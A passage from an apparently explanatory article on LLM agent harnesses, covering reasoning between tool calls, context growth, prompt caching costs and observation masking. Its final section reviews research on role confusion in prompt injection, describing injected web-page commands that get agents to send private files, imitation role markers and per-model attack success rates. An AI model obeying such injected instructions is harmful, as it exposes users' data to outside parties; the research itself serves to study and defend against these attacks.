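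So the ALFWorld results don't show that ReAct prompting gave models a general ability to plan new tasks. Verma and colleagues deliberately tested only that game, and their experiments aren't direct evidence about the results for HotpotQA, FEVER and WebShop.

### Models trained to think between tool calls

Current models can usually work without examples in the prompt, because their developers have trained them to use tools. Yao and colleagues saw an early sign of how much this training would matter when they tried ReAct on PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). With prompting alone, ReAct gave the worst HotpotQA results of the four basic formats, because the small models couldn't learn both reasoning and acting from six examples.

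The researchers then trained the small models on 3,000 ReAct trajectories that had ended in a correct answer, and did the same for the other formats. After this training, ReAct performed best of the four, and the 62-billion-parameter model using it beat every prompted version of the 540-billion-parameter one. Training on answers or reasoning without searches worked much worse. Yao and colleagues argue that it mostly teaches a model to memorise facts, while training on searches teaches it how to find them.

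Developers have since added reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. The model can learn which thoughts are useful without a person writing them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking can make hundreds of tool calls in a row and think between each, according to *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights*.

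*SMH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of smart-home tasks, tests whether thinking still helps by switching it off in DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model. In one of the benchmark's settings, the model did worse without thinking in all seven categories of simple tasks. Its score dropped by 2 points on questions about the state of the home and by 26 points on tasks that required it to use stored information about the user. But on ambiguous requests of medium difficulty, the model did 2 points better without thinking.

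*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a similar test on abstract puzzles. Its harness has a "think" tool, which lets the agent write private notes and does nothing else. Without the tool, the share of puzzles solved within two attempts fell from 57.5% to 51.75%, a drop of 5.75 points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 9). The cost per puzzle also fell by about a third, to $0.17. The researchers couldn't tell whether the notes helped because the agent had a separate place for them or because writing them gave it more tokens to work with.

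### Keeping or dropping earlier thoughts

Testing whether a model benefits from rereading its earlier thoughts requires a harness that lets it think before each action but deletes the thoughts from previous turns. Switching thinking off doesn't isolate this benefit, because it also removes the thinking before each action.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer MiniMax, defines the two alternatives. Let $r_t$, $a_t$ and $o_t$ be the thought, action and observation at turn $t$, let $H_t$ be the history at that turn, and let $\oplus$ mean "followed by". If the harness keeps the thoughts, the history grows like this:

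$$H_{t+1} = H_t \oplus (r_t, a_t) \oplus o_t$$

If it drops them, only the action and the observation remain:

$$H_{t+1} = H_t \oplus a_t \oplus o_t$$

In the second case, the invoice task's context shows that the model fetched an order, but the model has to work out again why it needed the order and what to check.

MiniMax (2025) published figures for this comparison after noticing that many people were running its M2 model in harnesses that dropped the thoughts by mistake. One cause was OpenAI's older and widely copied Chat Completions interface, which can't send reasoning back to the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* similarly compares that interface with OpenAI's newer one.

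| Model and benchmark | Thoughts dropped | Thoughts kept |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2, SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 67.2 | 69.4 |
| MiniMax-M2, xBench | 66.0 | 72.0 |
| MiniMax-M2, GAIA (questions that need several tools) | 67.9 | 75.7 |
| MiniMax-M2, BrowseComp (obscure facts on the web) | 31.4 | 44.0 |
| MiniMax-M2, Tau² (customer service) | 64 | 87 |
| GPT-5, Tau-Bench Retail (customer service) | 73.9 | 78.2 |

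Every score improved when the model kept its thoughts, but by very different amounts. One customer-service gain is five times the other, though the two results come from different versions of the benchmark and different models. MiniMax gives no error ranges. In its 2026 report, MiniMax says that keeping the thoughts helped most in deep search and software engineering, but gives no numbers. The 2025 figures are consistent with this for search, but the gain on software problems was the smallest of the five.

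The developers in these comparisons tested their own models. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on two Qwen3 models they hadn't developed, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used the multi-turn tasks in BFCL, a common benchmark for tool calls. Keeping the thoughts raised scores by about 2 to 5 points, averaged over three runs. This gain is noticeable because the smaller model, with its thoughts kept, scored only 22.7% on these tasks in a later experiment.

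Other details of the harness mattered just as much. Changing only the random seed could shift a multi-turn score by up to about 3 points. Putting the whole history into a single user message, instead of separate messages in the model's own chat template, lowered scores by 6 to 8 points even though the content was the same. A few extra instructions in the system prompt helped the smaller model about as much as reinforcement learning typically does. OpenAI describes the gains from its newer interface as statistically significant, but its GPT-5 comparison changed both the interface and the handling of the thoughts, so keeping the thoughts may not account for all 4 points.

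It's also hard to separate the value of the thoughts from the effects of training. OpenAI says in *The builder's guide to GPT-5.6* (2026) that it trained GPT-5.6 with its reasoning carried over from turn to turn. If a harness removes that reasoning, the model's score may fall partly because it wasn't trained to work without it. A model trained from the start without its earlier thoughts might do better. Comparing a model's scores with and without its earlier reasoning can show a developer how to run that model, but it can't show how much any model needs to reread its own reasoning.

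*DeepTool* (2026) describes another model trained by reinforcement learning to think between tool calls. Keeping its thoughts improved its results on all seven benchmarks, including a gain of 3.2% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. The same question about training applies to this result.

The largest reported differences come from ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games on which GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled in OpenAI's test. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in its standard harness, where the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The best score was 99.9% in a second harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories.

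ARC Prize also varied how much the model reasoned before each action. At the lowest setting, "none", there should be little or no hidden reasoning to keep, yet Astra scored 35.2% in the standard harness and 96.7% in the other harness. Most of that gap must have another cause, perhaps the summaries or a fuller record of earlier moves. So it is risky to credit the kept reasoning with all of the improvement at the higher settings, or with all of the gain that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol.

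François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, accepts tests run with a developer's own settings if the developer reports those settings and the cost. He also said that different settings create "a potential parity issue" between companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

Keeping earlier reasoning also saves the model from repeating work. DeepSeek's earlier R1 model dropped its reasoning whenever a new message arrived. When the company applied the same rule to tool use, the model had to reason through the whole problem again for every tool call, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). DeepSeek therefore kept the reasoning until the user's next message. ARC Prize likewise found that Astra used 49% fewer tokens in the second harness, counting only the cases it solved in both.

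Some harnesses send tool results to the model as user messages, so DeepSeek's rule would delete the model's earlier reasoning after every tool result. DeepSeek recommended running the model without thinking in those harnesses. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4 models no longer delete earlier reasoning in conversations that involve tools, even when the user writes again.

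### Planning everything first

An agent could instead do all its thinking at the start, write a plan and then carry it out. This uses fewer calls to the model and can also serve as a security measure, because text that arrives later can't change a fixed plan.

But a fixed plan can't allow for everything the tools might return. In the HotpotQA example about the Colorado orogeny, the search for "High Plains" returned two separate regions, and a fixed plan would have had no step for the extra search this required. The invoice task could go wrong in the same way if the supplier had sent two invoices or left out the order number.

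MiniMax argues in its 2026 report that front-loaded reasoning prevents the model from adapting to what it observes. Its experiment doesn't test this claim, because it removed earlier thoughts from a model that still reasoned at every turn.

Verma and colleagues came closer to a test when they moved all the thoughts in their examples to the start, and the GPT models did better that way. But the agents still chose each action after seeing the result of the last one, so they weren't tied to a plan. This suggests that an overall plan at the start can help an agent that then works step by step, but it doesn't show that the agent could have done without the observations.

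More planning can also help at every step. Holt, Pouplin and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, built an agent that uses a language model to imagine the consequences of several possible actions before it takes one. For each candidate action $a_i$, the model predicts the next observation $o'$ and the immediate reward $r'$, and estimates how promising the new situation is, written $\hat{V}(o')$. The agent then scores the action:

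$$Q(o_t, a_i) = r' - \lambda_{\text{step}} + \gamma \hat{V}(o')$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{step}}$ is a small penalty for each step, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. The agent repeats this for the actions that could follow, then takes one real action, reads the real result and plans again. With four candidates at each point and a depth of three, a full search takes up to 84 imagined steps for every real one.

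After each game, the agent also writes down short facts it has learned, such as the location of a hole in the ice, and uses them in later predictions. It keeps a fact only if adding it makes the model's predictions for the finished game more accurate.

This agent earned more total reward than ReAct on ALFWorld and two other text-based environments. The comparison favours this agent because, unlike ReAct, it carries information over from one game to the next. Holt and colleagues' tests also suggest that most of the improvement came from using the learned facts in the search. Imagining further ahead was much less useful without facts from real observations.

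## What happens as tool results pile up in the context?

As tool results accumulate, the model has more text to process on each call, and agents tend to make more mistakes. A harness can remove or summarise old results, but this sometimes increases the cost.

### How the reading adds up

Suppose an agent starts with a context of $L$ tokens and every turn adds $d$ more. The first call reads $L$ tokens, the second reads $L + d$, and call $k$ reads $L + (k-1)d$. Over $n$ calls, the model reads

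$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left[L + (k-1)d\right] = nL + \frac{d\,n(n-1)}{2}$$

If the context starts at 2,000 tokens and each call adds another 2,000, the last context in a 50-call task is 100,000 tokens long, but the model reads 2.55 million tokens over all 50 calls. This total grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, so in a 100-call task the model reads about four times as much, or 10.1 million tokens.

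Most of this text comes from tools. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found that observations made up about 84% of an average turn in SWE-agent, a harness for fixing software. If the same share holds in the 50-call example, each turn contains 1,680 tokens of observation and 320 of thought and tool call. By the last call, observations make up 82% of the context, and a 40-token request like the clerk's makes up 0.04%.

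### Reusing the work on an unchanged beginning

The model provider doesn't have to repeat all the computation for text it has just processed. For each token, the model calculates intermediate values called key-value states, which it uses to refer back to that token later. OpenAI's servers can save these states and reuse them if the next request begins with exactly the same tokens, according to its developer documentation. This is prefix caching, which providers usually call prompt caching. It suits a ReAct loop because each new context is normally the old one with another turn at the end.

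On most OpenAI models from GPT-5.6 onwards, reading a token from the cache costs a tenth of the ordinary input price, and storing one costs 1.25 times the ordinary price. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, most Claude models have the same rates, but cached tokens on Claude Fable 5.1 cost a fortieth of the ordinary price. In the 50-call example, 100,000 tokens are new, and the other 2.45 million can be read from the cache. At Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 5, the input would cost $12.75 without caching and $1.85 with it.

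In the example, 96% of input tokens come from the cache, and real agents reuse about as much. *Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites records of 8,058 sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, in which the share was 95.6%.

Anthropic keeps the saved states for five minutes by default, counted from the start of the last request that used them. If a tool runs for ten minutes, the next call has to process the whole context again at full price, unless the developer has paid extra for a one-hour cache.

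Caching doesn't always make an agent faster, either. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) compared several ways of caching long tasks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It reports that costs fell for all four models tested, but that caching the whole context could slow responses down because the servers also spent time storing tool results. Caching only the system prompt gave the most consistent benefit across cost and speed. For a long task, though, this gives up most of the saving. In the 50-call example, it would cover 98,000 of the 2.45 million reusable tokens.

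### Why editing early text is expensive

A token's key-value states depend on all the text before it. If the harness changes something near the beginning of the context, the saved states for everything after the change no longer apply, and the model has to process that text again.

Yang and colleagues give a rule for when removing text is still worthwhile. Let $B$ be the number of tokens removed, $S$ the number of tokens after the cut, $R$ the number of calls still to come, and $c$ the price of a cached token as a fraction of the full price. The removal saves $cB$ on each remaining call, but the $S$ tokens lose their discount once. It therefore pays only if

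$$R\,c\,B > (1-c)\,S$$

In their example, the harness deletes an old result of 1,000 tokens that has 5,000 tokens after it, and cached tokens cost a tenth of the full price. The deletion saves the equivalent of 100 full-price tokens per call but immediately costs 4,500, so it breaks even after 45 further calls. With no cache discount ($c = 1$), the right-hand side is zero and any deletion saves money.

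Adding text causes a similar problem, because it is billed again on every later call. Yang and colleagues put relevant code into the prompt in advance so that the agent wouldn't have to look for it. The agents ran 18–34% fewer read and search commands, but in the main experiments the runs cost 33–42% more, with cached tokens priced at a tenth of the normal rate. The agents showed no measurable increase in the number of problems solved.

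### Accuracy in long contexts

A context can fit within the model's window and still be too long for the model to use well. In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) tested this with ReAct agents on 15 office-style tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and emails into a spreadsheet. They kept the instructions the same but varied how much text the agent would have to read through its tools, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each model made 75 attempts at each length.

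| Model (context window) | 8K | 32K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (200K) | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (400K) | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (1,050K) | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (130K) | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

Some of the failures at the right of the table occurred because the harness cut off the oldest text when a context no longer fit in the model's window. But Gemini's window was four times as long as the longest setting, and its success rate still fell by almost three quarters. All four models date from 2025, and these results may be too pessimistic for their newer successors.

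The mistakes were often simple. In one run, the agent had to find certain products in a shop's catalogue. It fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. Another agent correctly read a machine's vibration level as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. A third ignored an explicit instruction to keep the column names in a file. Beyond 96,000 tokens, most models also stopped making more tool calls, even though there was more to read.

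However, the longer versions of these tasks add more than text. A shop with more products also takes more steps to search and offers more chances to go wrong. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tried to separate the effect of extra text from that of extra steps by running tasks of 2 to 32 steps with an ordinary context, a compressed one and one padded with extra text. Each doubling of the number of steps reduced the odds of success by about 36% with the ordinary context, about 33% with the padded one and 50% with the compressed one. The difference between the ordinary and padded contexts was not statistically significant.

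The study therefore attributes the decline to the number of dependent steps. The padded agents still did worse than the ordinary ones at every number of steps, so the extra text did some harm, but it didn't make long tasks disproportionately harder. This result is a reason not to compress the context simply because it is long.

*AgentLongBench* (2026) also found that accuracy dropped sharply as tasks got longer, and that length alone didn't explain the drop. Models had trouble keeping track of things that changed over many steps, and they did worse when the answer was buried in dense tool logs, even when the total length was the same.

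### Masking compared with summaries

Observation masking replaces older observations with a short placeholder, such as a note that some lines have been omitted, and keeps all the thoughts and tool calls. If the harness keeps the last $M$ observations, the model at turn $t$ sees the results of turns $t-M$ to $t-1$ in full and a placeholder for each earlier one. With $M = 10$, the model at turn 30 can still read the results of turns 20 to 29.

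Lindenbauer and colleagues compared masking old observations with a more elaborate method, in which a model summarises old turns. They ran SWE-agent on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, with up to 250 turns per problem. Masking kept the last ten observations. In the summary method, once 31 turns had accumulated, the harness summarised the oldest 21 and left the last ten unchanged. Each new summary incorporated the previous one.

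| Model | Measure | Everything kept | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Solved | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| | Cost per problem | $1.12 | $0.55 | $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | Solved | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% |
| | Cost per problem | $0.51 | $0.46 | $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | Solved | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| | Cost per problem | $1.29 | $0.61 | $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Solved | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% |
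| | Cost per problem | $0.41 | $0.18 | $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Solved | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% |
| | Cost per problem | $0.56 | $0.24 | $0.25 |

Masking cut the cost by at least half in four of the five configurations. The fifth, Qwen3-32B with thinking, had runs too short to benefit much. Masking was also cheaper than summarising in every configuration except Qwen3-32B without thinking.

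The effect on solved problems is less clear. Qwen3-Coder's gain of 1.4 points is well within the margin of error of about 4 points either way. Gemini with thinking had the only statistically significant changes, losing 4 points with masking and 9 with summaries. Masking mostly preserved accuracy in this study, but it doesn't seem safe for every model.

Summaries cost more partly because writing them takes extra model calls, which accounted for up to 7.2% of the total cost. They also made some runs longer. Gemini without thinking averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to give up.

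They also combined the two methods on 50 problems, masking old observations throughout and writing a summary only after a much longer stretch. This cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone. The best settings depend on the harness. In OpenHands, another coding harness, keeping only the last ten observations made the agent do much worse, possibly because OpenHands keeps failed attempts in the history and these take up some of the ten places. Masking matched the summaries there only after the researchers adjusted that number.

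### Masking in the 50-call example

At the last call of the example, the context holds 49 observations. Masking all but the last ten removes 65,520 tokens and leaves 34,480 (ignoring the few tokens in each placeholder). Observations then make up 49% of the context instead of 82%. Over all 50 calls, masking reduces the number of tokens the model reads by 51%, from 2.55 million to 1.24 million.

Caching changes the comparison. From call 12 onwards, the harness masks one more observation before every call, about ten turns back, so the model has to process the last ten turns again even though only one is new. The table gives the cost in full-price tokens, excluding the surcharge for storing text in the cache.

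| Method | Tokens read | From the cache | Cost with no cache discount | Cost with cached tokens at a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 2,550,000 | 2,450,000 | 2,550,000 | 345,000 |
| Mask all but the last ten, every turn | 1,240,000 | 438,000 | 1,240,000 | 846,000 |
| Mask all but the last ten once, at call 30 | 1,880,000 | 1,756,000 | 1,880,000 | 299,000 |

Masking at every turn halves the cost of the task if there is no discount. With a discount, it makes the task almost two and a half times as expensive, whereas masking once, in a large batch, saves 13%.

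Yang and colleagues found the same reversal in real runs. They masked all but the last ten observations for two Qwen models working on 201 software problems. This cut costs by 19% and 25% without a cache discount, but raised them by 116% and 87% when cached tokens were a tenth of the normal price. The share of problems solved barely changed. With the same discount, masking in batches whenever their rule predicted a saving cost 2–3% more than keeping every observation.

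The rule assumes that the agent will take the same actions whether or not its context is altered, but in practice agents that were missing information ran for longer. None of the 33 combinations of method, model and harness was cheaper than leaving the context alone across the whole range of current prices. Some saved money in particular cases. For GLM-4.7-Flash, whose runs are long, one form of masking saved 17% when cached tokens were a tenth of the price of uncached ones.

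### When masking improves accuracy

Search agents collect a lot of irrelevant text, so removing it might help them more than it helps coding agents. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept only the last five observations and compared models of very different sizes on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard questions with a fixed collection of documents. The agents could reopen any page whose text the harness had masked.

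With a good search tool, masking raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score from 62.9% to 74.6%, the largest gain in the study. GPT-OSS-120B stayed at about 79%, and Tongyi-DeepResearch, which had the best score without masking, fell from 80.7% to 79.6%. On GAIA, with live web search, masking lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score from 72.8% to 68.0%.

Zhang and colleagues measured the models' attention to different parts of the context and found that they largely ignored old observations. Masking removes these observations and leaves room for more searching. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B made about 54 more tool calls per question with masking. A stronger model can already pick out the useful parts of a long context, so masking is more likely to remove something it would have used. But masking can still help a strong model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max scored 80.5% without masking and gained 3.8 points with it.

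### What the laboratories offer

Anthropic's servers can automatically replace old tool results with placeholders. By default, they do this once the context exceeds 100,000 tokens, and they keep the three most recent results. The 50-call example would end just before that point, but a 51st call would trigger clearing and reduce the context from 102,000 tokens to about 23,000. Because each clearing invalidates the cache, developers can set a minimum number of tokens to remove at a time. They can also exempt particular tools from clearing. If the agent has a memory tool, Claude receives a warning before clearing starts so that it can save important details to a file.

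Anthropic reported in 2025 that clearing tool results improved performance by 29% in an internal test on search tasks, or by 39% when combined with the memory tool. In a separate test with 100 turns of web search, clearing reduced token use by 84%. These are the company's figures for its own product.

Anthropic and OpenAI also offer summaries, which they call compaction. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes two versions, one that runs when the developer asks for it and one that runs when the context reaches a set length. Claude writes a summary that replaces the older turns, and the developer can keep the latest turns word for word. OpenAI offers the same choice of timing but encrypts the compacted history, so the developer can't check what it has kept or left out. A summary can also restate text from a tool result in the model's own words, which makes it harder to tell who wrote the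 original.

Zeng and colleagues tested their own versions of these features on the tasks with 128,000 tokens to read. They also let the models call tools from a program, as GPT-5.6 can.

| Model | No change | Clear tool results | Summarise | Call tools from a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38.7% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.3% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.7% | 12.0% | 13.3% | 24.0% |

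Clearing and summarising changed the results by only one or two successes in 75 attempts. This may understate what they can do for GPT-5.2 and Gemini, because the harness applied them to those two models only at 200,000 tokens. Without them, runs averaged 141,000 tokens for GPT-5.2 and 101,000 for Gemini, so many runs probably never reached that threshold.

Calling tools from a program helped all three models and shortened their runs. A program can go through every page of a catalogue without putting each page into the context. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 34.0% to 40.0% with the researchers' version and to 49.3% with Anthropic's. But its score fell to 26.7% in Anthropic's full agent harness, which also lets the model hand work to separate worker agents.

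## Why can a model mistake whose words it is reading?

Even when a harness keeps every message intact and labels it correctly, the model can mistake someone else's words for the user's. The role tags are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label, and the model has to learn in training that the tags determine who is speaking. Experiments from 2026 suggest that it also relies on how the text sounds.

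### Labels in the same sequence as the text

The model first turns each token in its context into a list of numbers called an embedding. In the invoice task, the word "forward" would get the same embedding in the clerk's request as in the supplier's email. Each of the model's many layers then updates the token's numbers, now called its hidden state, using information from the tokens before it. By the middle layers, the hidden state of "forward" can reflect both the tag on its message and the words around it. No separate program checks the tag before the model uses the word.

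In principle, it isn't hard for a model to work out which role a message belongs to. It only needs to find the most recent of the reserved tokens that separate messages and read the role name next to it, as Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*. A two-layer network could do this, and large models have dozens of layers.

But training doesn't necessarily produce that rule. In ordinary training data, short requests tend to come from users and structured records from tools, so a model that infers the role from a message's content is nearly always right. So is a model that relies on anything resembling a role tag, reserved or not. These shortcuts fail only on unusual text, such as an email written to sound like the user. Unless the training data contained enough of that text, training would not have corrected the shortcuts.

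### Reading the role from hidden states

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested which cues models rely on to identify the source of text. They call it role confusion when a model treats text as if it came from a source other than the one its tag indicates. To measure this, they trained role probes, small classifiers that predict a token's role from its hidden state, without changing the model's own weights.

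Real conversations would make poor training data for such a probe. User messages carry user tags and also sound like users, so the probe might learn to recognise the style rather than the tags. Ye and colleagues avoided this by holding the text constant.

1. They took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens each from large text collections, leaving out anything written as instructions or chat.
2. They made a copy of each passage for each of five roles (system, user, the model's reasoning, the model's answer and tool), which gave 1,250 sequences with identical text in different tags.
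3. They ran the sequences through the model and recorded the hidden state of every token except the tags themselves.
4. At each layer, they trained a probe to predict the role from a single token's hidden state.

The probe is a multinomial logistic regression. For a token with hidden state $h_t$, it gives each role $r$ a probability

$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{e^{w_r \cdot h_t + b_r}}{\sum_{r'} e^{w_{r'} \cdot h_t + b_{r'}}}$$

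where training sets the weights $w_r$ and the constant $b_r$ for each role. Ye and colleagues call the probability for the user role Userness and the probability for the tool role Toolness. The same words appeared in all five kinds of tag, so the words couldn't help the probe. It could only learn the trace that a tag leaves on the text inside it. The researchers also added random filler where needed, so that a token's position wouldn't reveal its role.

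Ye and colleagues then tried the probes on real conversations. In one, a user asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's answers scored 96% on the probe for answers. They still scored 92% with all the tags removed, and 92% with the whole conversation inside user tags, where they scored only 1% on the probe for user text. The probe had learned from tags alone, yet it responded to the style of an answer when the tag was missing or wrong. The researchers conclude that the model has much the same internal representation for text tagged as an answer and text that sounds like one.

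In a larger test on 200 conversations, they measured the Userness of the users' messages in four models, first with the correct tags and then with each whole conversation inside tool tags. If the tags determined the role, Userness would drop to about zero in tool tags and Toolness would rise to about 100%.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
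| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Changing the tag lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 points, and the text still registered as 76–88% user text. A model can also mistake text that resembles its own reasoning for reasoning it wrote.

This test is more extreme than an agent's usual situation, because the tool message contains the entire conversation and no genuine request comes before it. In 100 attacks on an agent that was carrying out a real request, the injected commands averaged 51% Userness and 33% Toolness. The tag seems to have more influence in that setting, but it still didn't fully determine how the model read the commands.

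A token's position in the sequence is another cue. When Ye and colleagues removed the tags from scrambled conversations, gpt-oss-20b represented the first tokens as almost entirely system text. They then inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens into the sequence, and the model represented it as only 5% system text. They ran this test on one model, and developers train the system role in different ways, so other models may behave differently.

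### Does confusion predict what an agent does?

To test whether the probe score predicts behaviour, Ye and colleagues measured Userness during attacks on an agent that ran gpt-oss-20b in a ReAct loop. The user asked the agent to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a private file to an outside address. The command stayed the same, but the researchers prepared 212 framings for it. Some presented it as the user's, some as tool output, and some gave no source. In each of 1,000 attempts, they combined a framing with one of ten Wikipedia articles and measured the average Userness of the command before the model wrote its next output.

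They then sorted the attempts by Userness. The agent sent the file in 2% of attempts in the lowest group and 70% in the highest, and the rate rose fairly steadily in between.

Framings that claimed to come from the user might simply be better attacks, regardless of what happens in the hidden states. To check, Ye and colleagues estimated the probability $p$ of success from both Userness and the claimed role:

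$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 + 6.01\,U + 0.84\,D_{\text{user}} - 0.64\,D_{\text{tool}}$$

Here $U$ is Userness on a scale from 0 to 1. $D_{\text{user}}$ is 1 if the framing presents the command as the user's and 0 otherwise, and $D_{\text{tool}}$ is the equivalent for tools. Both are 0 if the framing attributes the command to the model itself. In that case, the estimated success rate is 10% when Userness is 0 and 70% when it is 0.5, so Userness helps to predict success even among framings that claim the same role. Claiming the user's role raises the estimate about as much as increasing Userness by 0.14.

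The researchers changed the wording around the command but did not directly change the hidden states, so a framing could raise both Userness and compliance without the higher Userness causing the compliance. The result also comes from one fairly small model and one command.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the role probes to two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B. They measured how strongly injected text registered as system text, using 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts for each model. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The role probes reached 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma for successful attacks, and 0.63 and 0.76 respectively for attacks that the model resisted.

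Perceived role is therefore associated with attack success in these models too, although the separation on Gemma is small. Another signal did better, reaching 0.95 and 0.89 for successful attacks. It measures how far the model's attention (the weight it gives to each earlier token) shifts away from the user's instruction. Gupta and Tembey describe their version of the role probes as exploratory, so the comparison isn't fair, but it suggests that an attack's success depends on more than the role the model assigns to the text.

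### Style is only one of the cues

Ye and colleagues argue that cues that can be faked, above all style, override the tags. Edelman and colleagues find more mixed results, with models using both the content of a message and its apparent structure.

Researchers put a conversation in the model's context, picked a few words that occurred only once, and asked whether the message containing them was a tool result. In one version, they merged several genuine messages from different roles into a single message without markers between them, so only the content could mislead the model. In the other, they filled the messages with random web text and added imitation markers made of ordinary tokens, so only the structure could mislead it.

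Gemini 3.6 Flash made mistakes because of the imitation markers, but hardly ever because of the content. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with misleading structure. A model that relied on the reserved tokens alone would show neither pattern.

Misleading content and structure together were far more effective. Edelman and colleagues measured this with AgentDojo, a set of simulated tool-use tasks for testing prompt injection. An agent might refuse an injected task because it recognises the source or because it would refuse that task from anyone. To separate these two reasons, the researchers compared how often each model did the same tasks when the user requested them and when the request was injected.

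| Model | User asked | Tool result asked | Second rate as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

Claude Opus 5 was about as willing to act on instructions in the tool result as on instructions from the user. These figures don't estimate how often deployed agents go wrong, because the researchers wrote the injections to imitate a user and let them contain any characters, some of which a real tool might filter out. But the table does show that role confusion isn't limited to small open models.

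Edelman and colleagues also studied how training could produce this weakness. They trained a tiny two-layer model in stages that imitate the training of a real one. After it had learned to hold ordinary conversations, it identified roles by content and ignored imitation markers. They then trained it to resist misleading content. This worked, but the model began to identify roles by the imitation markers instead, and still did not learn to rely on the reserved tokens.

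The same thing happened on a larger scale with Qwen3.5-27B. Training it against imitation markers gave it no protection from misleading content. Training it against misleading content helped slightly with a few kinds of imitation marker, where its accuracy reached at most 36%, but did not help with imitations of Qwen's own markers. A model can therefore do well against the attacks it was trained on without reading roles from the tags.

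Edelman and colleagues see role confusion as a failure to generalise from training data and accept that better data might remove it entirely in future models. Ye and colleagues also expect training to catch particular attacks, but argue that the underlying confusion will remain until models represent roles properly. The Qwen experiment supports this argument, although two rounds of fine-tuning on one model can't show what a developer could achieve with a much wider range of examples.

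Edelman and colleagues also criticize Ye and colleagues' probes, which were trained on single messages, as inconsistent. Their own probes, trained on made-up conversations of random tokens, were much better at picking out injected text that had fooled the model. The exact percentages from the earlier probes therefore deserve some caution. But the newer probes support the central finding, since they also show models representing parts of a tool result as something other than tool output.

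### When the system and the user disagree

Role tags are meant to show how much authority a message has, as well as who wrote it. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks roles by authority, like the one OpenAI gives for Harmony. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether six models from 2024 gave system instructions priority over user instructions.

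The researchers combined 100 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, with six pairs of incompatible rules. One rule might require at least ten sentences and the other fewer than five. They put one rule in the system message and the other in the user message, then swapped them, which gave 1,200 prompts. A program could check the answers because all the rules concerned things like length, language and capital letters.

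| Model | One rule, no conflict | Conflict, system rule obeyed | Conflict, with labelled rules and a stated priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 79.7% |
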